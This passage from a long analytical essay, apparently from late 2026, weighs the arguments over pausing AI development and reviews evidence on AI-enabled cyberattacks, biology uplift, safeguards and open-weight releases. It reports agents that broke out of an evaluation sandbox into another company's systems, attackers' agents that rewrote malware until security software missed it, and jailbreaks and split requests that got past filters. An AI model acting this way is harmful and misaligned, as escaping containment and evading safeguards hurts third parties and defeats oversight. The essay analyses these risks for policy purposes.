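- it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

A president who halted AI training by executive order to prevent misuse would be doing all three.

Their practical objection to restricting access is that it would not work for long. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public, hostile states can match the best models within months, and open-weight models are only months behind. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and perhaps control where researchers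 travel. Kapoor and Narayanan challenged supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

### Resilience, and the danger of concentrated control

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. The remedy was better software, faster repairs, and payments to outsiders who reported flaws. People also built free programs that search for flaws automatically, on a scale humans couldn't match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders got more out of them because they had better access to their own systems.

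The same reasoning applies to biology, where an attacker still has to get and handle dangerous materials. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances, and these precautions work whether the attacker's plan came from a model or a textbook.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, started out more alarmed but reached a similar conclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she basically agreed that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society cannot reliably stop them. But she did not think it followed that the only answer is to keep advanced models out of most people's hands.

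Restricting access could also create new dangers. Governments would gain lasting authority over what people may build, publish and study, and would be tempted to extend it to the next powerful technology. The United States once controlled exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about harm from people and companies using AI for their own ends, such as deeper inequality, and they expect such harm to increase if only a few institutions control the best systems. Restrictions could also weaken security, because a country that relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defenses if someone found a much cheaper way to train it.

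Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that building resilience takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not good at this. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Restricting a model for a few months would be worthwhile if defenders used that time to fix the flaws the model could find. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this too, since they think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They are much closer to advocates of a restricted release than to those of a pause.

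Resilience also helps mainly with harms that people survive. It offers little protection against extinction or an irreversible loss of control, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that such an outcome is very unlikely. Their argument for this depends on the gap between AI's capability and its power.

That gap may be narrower than they think. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mistake of conflating intelligence* pointed out that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share what it has learned. Humans also owe their power mostly to acting in groups. And an AI doesn't need to seize money or permissions, because people keep giving it both to make it more useful. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can stay safe by controlling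 AI systems without aligning them.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The following summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) then conceded, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, trusted companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

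They now think the evidence on cyberattacks justifies urgent action. By this they mean making companies legally liable for what their agents do, investing in better ways to control agents, and setting standards for how AI companies run themselves. They even described such standards as a way to "pace the frontier".

They also took some comfort from the break-in. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to do serious harm, so the public learned of the problem early, as one would expect if AI advances without sudden jumps. This is a fair reading of that incident, but people can count only the incidents they notice, and they would notice fewer if agents were better at concealment.

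Narayanan's other concession matters more to the dispute over a pause. The 2025 guide said the framework would apply even if AI began to improve itself. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote speech to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", and he doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

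The framework therefore depends on a forecast. Amodei and Pachocki expect the development that Narayanan names as the exception. If they are right, the slow adoption of electricity or chatbots in offices is weak evidence of what will follow.

### The doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence

Two days after Coxon's resignation, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether one is possible. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn largely by predicting text. Newport thinks that making LLMs bigger will not be nearly enough to produce superintelligence and that many major inventions are still needed.

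Newport regards recursive self-improvement as a way to avoid this problem. Developers who cannot explain how to build a superintelligence can say that their models will work it out, an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s. Newport has a point about the logic, since a promise that AI will discover the missing method is not evidence that such a method exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious than his description suggests. It treats full self-improvement as a possibility and points to how much of the company's work AI has taken over, from short pieces of code in 2023 to whole files by 2026.

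Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote with the computer scientist Jacob Browning in 2023 that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". They argued that words are a poor substitute for the world they describe, and that a system would have to learn about the world by interacting with it, much as a child learns how objects fall long before being able to explain it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes the paper, along with LeCun's 2024 remark that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades".

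Many other researchers shared LeCun's doubts. Brookings cited a March 2025 report in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world.

Some of the evidence behind these doubts is now badly out of date. In July 2025 Brookings reported that gains from larger training runs had hit a wall, and saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, listed what had happened by late November 2026:

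- AI had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software.
- It had produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward.
- A mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on that list.
- METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was helping to build them.

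Experts often underestimated such progress. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven track records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

None of this directly refutes LeCun and Browning, whose claim was about systems trained on language alone. Developers now also train models by rewarding success at tasks, so LeCun could be right about the limits of training on text and still wrong about how far today's companies will get. The survey has a similar limitation, because "current approaches" meant those of early 2025, and they had changed by late 2026.

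The remaining technical doubt is more limited. The results that Williams listed come mainly from fields where a computer can check the answer, and Brookings had already noticed in 2025 that the newer gains were concentrated there. Progress in the physical world looks slower. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, a modest goal compared with the Riemann hypothesis. This unevenness is little reassurance about self-improvement, however, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments that a computer can score.

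Williams is skeptical that superintelligence is imminent. But he argues that the best skeptical arguments show only that change may be slower, less even and less dramatic than alarmed observers expect, not that they are wrong about its direction. The debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project supports his argument. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil is the more skeptical of the two, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but a 20 percent chance within about two years is still substantial.

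Someone can predict AI's capabilities correctly and still be wrong about their consequences. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop through 2026, which Williams cites as a success. Narayanan and Kapoor called its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but said its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo admitted to one of them.

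Newport's conclusion is also narrower than his title. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but mayhem that does enough damage is itself a catastrophe. He also criticized OpenAI, comparing its testing before the Hugging Face break-in to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He wants outside intervention because he thinks people who believe they are racing to build a superintelligence will not become careful on their own.

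### Present harms and the companies' motives

Many critics think that AI companies benefit from their own talk of extinction. It impresses investors, they argue, and might frighten lawmakers into writing rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which would hurt small rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favor.

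But a person can have a selfish reason to say something true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, described three camps: people who fear AI, people who think its makers are fooling everyone, and people who are unsure. They proposed a fourth for people who think the makers may be fooling everyone and that AI may kill everyone anyway.

Self-interest justifies giving less weight to an executive's unsupported word, but not ignoring evidence that others can check, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, or warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has left the industry, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction did not seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Skeptics can also be suspected of self-interest. Brookings, which played down the near-term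 danger, disclosed that Meta is one of its donors, while stating that no donation had influenced the article. Brookings's and Anthropic's arguments should both be judged on their merits.

Newport thinks the marketing theory misses what drives these companies. He allowed that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have encouraged its risky testing. But as he talked to people connected to the industry, he increasingly came to think that they sincerely believe in superintelligence and that this belief explains much of their recklessness.

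The companies' motives are more useful for judging their proposals than for judging their descriptions of the danger. An executive may honestly fear superintelligence and still prefer the remedy that burdens rivals most. It is useful to ask who would gain from a licensing scheme or a common limit on the pace of AI development, and the answer does not depend on whether the fear behind it is justified.

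A separate complaint is that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors said the 2023 open letter neglected such harms, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few hands. Brookings argued that officials and researchers have limited time and money and should spend most of it on the more urgent risks. It welcomed governments' loss of interest in extinction risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

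Failed forecasts give this argument some support. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections soon, but this had not happened by September 2025. Meanwhile, chatbots that flatter users had contributed to delusions in some of them, which surprised most observers. A society that prepares mainly for the disasters experts imagine may neglect people who are already being harmed.

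Amber Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press, argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that phrases such as "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts" make software sound like a mind and misdirect both the public and the law. If people describe the Hugging Face break-in as an escape, for example, they may think less about the company that ran the test without adequate barriers.

Even described without metaphor, the incident was harmful. OpenAI ran programs that broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to, and the damage is the same whether or not the programs had minds.

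Efforts to address present and future harms do not always compete. Liability for what AI agents do, mandatory incident reports and outside testing would help with both. The two compete more directly for money and lawmakers' time, and which should come first depends on how far away the larger danger is. Brookings put the larger danger second because general intelligence seemed "remote", but warned that building such systems would be extremely risky until researchers made progress on misalignment. Someone who accepts this reasoning but expects such systems within a few years should therefore put the larger danger first.

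### China and the cost of delay

Donald Trump stated the strategic objection bluntly in a September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, which Sinha quoted: "Whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." On this view, a country that restrains its own AI development is choosing to lose to its rivals.

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still oppose emergency measures. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view of AI as just another tool but says their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that because AI is so unlike earlier technologies, the United States and its allies must not slow their defenses while adversaries speed up their attacks. The more dangerous AI is, the worse it would be to face a hostile government that has better AI.

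Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, argues on more commercial grounds that America leads when the rest of the world builds on American technology, so limits on what American companies may sell help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia would profit from looser limits, though again that does not make him wrong. But his argument is hard to reconcile with the view that one side will win the AI race for good, because anyone who holds that view has good reason not to sell powerful chips to China. Thompson could see the sense in letting Nvidia sell them if AI is a normal technology.

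America's short lead makes a long pause risky, but it also weakens the case for racing. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how fast rival states catch up, racing will not secure the lead, because rivals will soon copy each advance. The strategic objection also assumes that the winner could control what it built, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

The objection that emergency measures would give China the lead is weak against an agreement that also binds China, if each side can check that the other is complying. It is also weak against rules that require companies to test their agents more safely. Newport argues that his proposal would not give China the lead, because it would change how a few companies work and leave other AI research alone.

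Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion might come, but they agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will eventually need a global treaty. If a government announces that the winner takes everything, its rival has a strong reason not to sign a treaty.

A pause in AI development could also cause deaths by delaying medical treatments. Anthropic itself expects that AI able to build its successors could do enormous good in science and health care. Suppose the next few generations of AI would produce treatments that save 500,000 people a year. A pause that delayed those treatments by two years would lead to a million deaths, which is itself a catastrophe. Almost nobody would notice these deaths, because no one could identify the patients the treatments would have saved.

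A pause in training would still leave doctors and scientists with the models they already have. Newport adds that some of the most useful scientific systems, such as those that predict protein structures, have little to do with large language models. His point is less reassuring now that general-purpose models have begun to solve famous problems in mathematics, because models that can do that may become valuable in medicine too.

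A pause would postpone the benefits of AI, while extinction would end them forever, so a small reduction in the chance of extinction could justify a considerable delay. The comparison is much closer for a catastrophe that kills a million people. In that case, advocates of a pause would have to show that it prevents more deaths than the delay causes.

### Which objections deny the danger

Of these objections, only the technical doubt is a denial of the danger that most worries advocates of a halt. Newport holds that doubt most firmly, but he still wants someone to restrain the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an uncontrollable superintelligence, but they take cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. On those threats, they object mainly to restricting access as the remedy.

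People can suspect the companies' motives without disputing the danger or the remedy, although their suspicion is a good reason to look closely at any remedy the companies propose. Those who put present harms first, as Brookings did, deny that the larger danger is urgent but not that it exists. The arguments about competition with China and lost benefits are objections only to the remedy. Someone can share Irving's 50 percent estimate of the chance of extinction and still oppose an American pause because they think China would take the same risk anyway.

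## Whether people can use today's models to cause mass harm

Many opponents of emergency measures, including Kapoor and Narayanan, accept that criminals and hostile states may use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Researchers can also study misuse more directly than other dangers, because they can measure in experiments how much a model helps people. No known attack using AI has come close to killing a million people or doing $100 billion in damage. But most of the evidence concerns models weaker than the best ones available in December 2026.

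### How much a model adds

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 0.01. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected number rises to 0.1. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 0.09. There would still be about a 90 percent chance that every attempt failed. But if each success killed a million people, the model would add 90,000 expected deaths.

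The calculation treats several things as fixed that a model could change. More people might try an attack if it looked easier, or fewer if they feared an AI company was watching their accounts. Defenders might use the same model to find weaknesses first, and a vaccine or a quick repair could limit the harm from a successful attack.

The calculation also assumes that all attackers are alike. Ten trained specialists with a 1 in 1,000 chance each would add another 0.01 expected successes, the same number as the 1,000 novices without AI, so a study of novices alone would miss half of this combined risk.

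Finally, the answer depends on what a new model is compared with. It may look dangerous compared with the internet alone but add almost nothing to what people can do with a rival model that anyone can already download.

### Tests of Mythos

Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models. The company announced the first, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and withheld it from general release. The best public measurements of its hacking ability are in the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

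The institute first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

A real attack strings many such steps together, so the institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower,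 in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes the kind of equipment that controls physical machinery, and no model had completed it before.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the testers did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is only partly reassuring, because many hospitals and schools are weakly defended too.

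OpenAI also has such a model. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold of cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage, with the model carrying out attacks largely by itself. The company described the case two months later in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). By the following summer this way of working had spread to every class of attacker that the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December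 2025 to August 2026, includes these cases:

- A group whose methods fit Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went unnoticed.
- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They stole more than a terabyte from another firm.
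- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organizations. One of its automated programs turned up more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month.
- One activist, using stolen access to Claude, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

The main change is who can do this work and how fast they can do it. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

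None of these attacks was close to a catastrophe. One criminal hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from stolen data, and the higher figure is one forty-thousandth of $100 billion. Victims usually lose more than a thief gains, but for the theft from 200 customers to reach $100 billion, each would have had to lose $500 million on average. The nearest thing to physical danger was criminals' claim that they could control the current in home electric-car chargers.

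This record is incomplete because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, attackers also used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than Mythos. The cases therefore show what criminals and spies can do with those weaker models, but provide little evidence of what they could do with Mythos.

Data theft is also unlikely to cause enough harm to count as catastrophic. An attacker would more plausibly cause that much harm by disabling something millions of people depend on at once, such as a power grid, a payment system or the encryption that protects both.

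### The weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Someone who found a shortcut might be able to read private messages or forge the signatures that computers use to verify payments and software updates.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they did not say which algorithms were affected. They wrote that the weaknesses "aren’t an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted those standards to withstand future quantum computers.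 Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

US agencies had disclosed the discoveries three days earlier, in statements that are hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the NSA and two other agencies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be right if an attack is possible but too slow or expensive to use widely. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is near. Outsiders cannot check this until someone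 discloses which algorithms are affected and what an attack costs.

The trend in what models can do is clearer than the present danger. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two findings by researchers using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Just over four months later, the companies were announcing weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day. Two of them found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too.

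The timing may favor defenders. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking encryption, because the world is already replacing its old encryption methods. But large organizations take years to replace them, and the new methods can't protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored.

These findings are the closest AI has come to a cyber capability of catastrophic scale. The people who found the weaknesses reported them, and no known attack has used them.

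### The same abilities in defenders' hands

Kapoor and Narayanan noted that earlier tools for finding software flaws helped defenders more than attackers, and the same may be true of these models. Defenders also have a head start because the leading companies give them the strongest models first. Anthropic supplies Mythos to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI restricts Astra in a similar way.

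Repairs take time, however, because a company has to write a fix and then every customer has to install it. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs, and then attack customers who have not yet installed it. Defenders used to slow spies down by learning to recognize their tools, but in Anthropic's Russian case, the group's agents could rebuild a tool as soon as defenders recognized it.

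NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint warning from intelligence agencies in June 2026 that the time left to prepare was "not years, it is months". In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) singled out hospitals and water treatment plants as targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the letter also said AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. The intelligence agencies, unlike some of the letter's signatories, do not sell security products.

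Better models will probably help a large software company more than they help its attackers. A small water utility with old equipment and no security staff is much worse off, and it gains little from a model that finds flaws if nobody there can install the fixes.

### Biological weapons: answering questions and doing the work

A biological attack could kill far more people than a cyberattack. There are no known AI-assisted attacks, so the evidence comes from tests and experiments.

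The models do extremely well on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR 2026). But experts write these questions in technical terms and supply the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask, or may miss errors in the answers. Laboratory work also depends on skills learned by practice and demonstration, such as keeping a sample free of contamination. And an attacker would need materials, equipment and a way to avoid attention, which these tests don't measure.

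Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this ability helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off, while the other could use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials.

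In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent, and got further through most of the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only nine of the 153 people completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a model had that effect on a whole attack, the expected successes in the earlier calculation would rise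 from 0.01 to 0.014, not to 0.1. But an attack has many steps, and if AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent steps, overall success would be more than five times as likely.

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on screen, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written tests. Still, the two experiments used models of the same generation, so the difference in results comes mostly from the kind of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that AI may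 help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

The gap could narrow as machines take over more of the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. In one laboratory test, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. A novice with access to such a robot would need less manual skill, but would still need restricted materials and the judgment to decide what to make.

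Even a large improvement in novices' laboratory skills would not raise the number of attacks proportionally, because most people who gained those skills would still have no wish to hurt anyone. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold improvement in a future version of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

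### What the companies concluded about their own models

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could do this, although the finding is often quoted as if they had. Being unable to rule it out is a good reason for precautions but a weak basis for estimating the risk.

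Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

Within two months, Anthropic became less sure that its models were below CB-2, the higher threshold. It had found that Mythos Preview overcomplicated experiments and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones, according to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*. Two months later, it judged that the successor, Mythos 5, was still below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In one planning exercise, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed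 teams of specialists, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, again "with some uncertainty".

The null result from the 2025 trial does not show that the models of late 2026 are safe. The participants' main difficulty was getting accurate, specific help. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, for example, and a newer model that made fewer such mistakes could produce a different result. Hong and colleagues warned against using their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

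The trial also studied the people least likely to succeed. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September account all involved working scientists, some with state support, and the company did not accuse them of intending harm. One was planning research on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses. The company did not take these cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but they suggest that the people best able to misuse a strong model already want access to one. For such experts, the danger is mostly that AI lets them test more ideas, as GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argued.

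### How much safeguards help

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available only to approved organizations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Anthropic released the previous generation, it acknowledged that the model could do serious damage without safeguards. The danger Fable poses to the public therefore depends on how well its safeguards work.

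The safeguards work partly. In the bird flu case, they kept a capable scientist away from the best models. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from 2025 models. Criminals also steal other customers' access, and one reseller's service used a competitor's more permissive model for biology questions that Claude would refuse. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets hid its purpose by dividing the work among many sessions, and Anthropic's filters blocked many but not all of its requests. A reported jailbreak also led to the US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

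Stricter filters would stop more of this, but they would also block more legitimate users. Someone designing a vaccine may ask the same question as someone designing a weapon, and a filter cannot distinguish between them. In August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent because the filter was turning away too many legitimate users. It kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). After its investigations Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities was to approve users individually. Individual approval protects better than a filter, but it excludes capable researchers who lack the right institution or nationality.

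### Open-weight models

All these protections depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, and no one can monitor how they use it or suspend their account. Releasing the weights is therefore close to releasing the model without safeguards, however well the model scores on refusal tests.

The American company Reflection released an open-weight model called Beam in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refused or deflected 88.9 percent of harmful requests, and it rates the model's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as "Limited". Beam scored 48.5 percent on a test of molecular biology, where 33 percent was enough to beat the median expert. Seven of the 12 other open models in the comparison scored higher than Beam, and the best scored 59.3 percent.

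"Limited" here means that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. This standard is sensible for a single release, since people could have downloaded a stronger model with the same abilities even if Beam had been withheld, but it works poorly for a series of releases. If each of ten new models raised an attacker's chance of success by only 10 percent over the last, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the ten together would have made success 2.6 times as likely.

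A developer can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because a user can't restore missing knowledge as easily as they can switch off a model's refusals. Reflection filtered Beam's data for some harmful content but put off filtering for particular dangers until future models. GovAI also pointed out that AI agents can help people remove safeguards, so doing this may soon require less expertise.

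Restricting a company like Anthropic works only until open-weight models match the abilities being withheld. If the best open models are only months behind, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, withholding Mythos keeps its abilities scarce for months, which can be enough time to repair important software. The delay is much less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute vaccines against unknown diseases in a few months.

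### What would settle the question

For biology, the most useful experiment would be a larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues, using the models of late 2026. Both trained biologists and novices should carry a harmless substitute through the whole process instead of doing separate tasks. Some should use models with safeguards and others models without them, to measure how much protection the safeguards provide. If people with AI still did no better than people with the internet, the case for recalling a model on biological grounds would be weak. A fivefold improvement among trained biologists would be alarming, even if few of them would want to use that ability to cause harm.

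To assess the risk of cyberattacks, testers need networks that people and software are actively defending. The AI Security Institute plans such tests, which would show whether Mythos can get past the protections that banks and power companies use. Repair times matter as much, because stronger models may make the world safer if defenders can fix the flaws that AI finds faster than attackers can exploit them. The two companies could publish the affected cryptographic algorithms once most important systems have moved to the new standards.

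Outsiders also need to check the companies' judgments about biological thresholds, which currently rest largely on tests that the companies design and interpret themselves. These checks will have to be repeated often, because new models can soon make the results outdated. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later.

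## Whether today's models could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own

To cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, an AI system would need three things at once:

- a motive to act against its instructions, which need not involve malice, since an overriding drive to finish a task would be enough;
- the ability to do harm on a very large scale;
- the ability to carry on when people try to stop it.

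These can grow together. Skill at hacking, for example, helps a system both do damage and get around the people trying to shut it down. But evidence for one is not evidence for the rest, and the incidents of 2026 support some much more strongly than others.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26, describe the incident.

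OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a specific flaw in a program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

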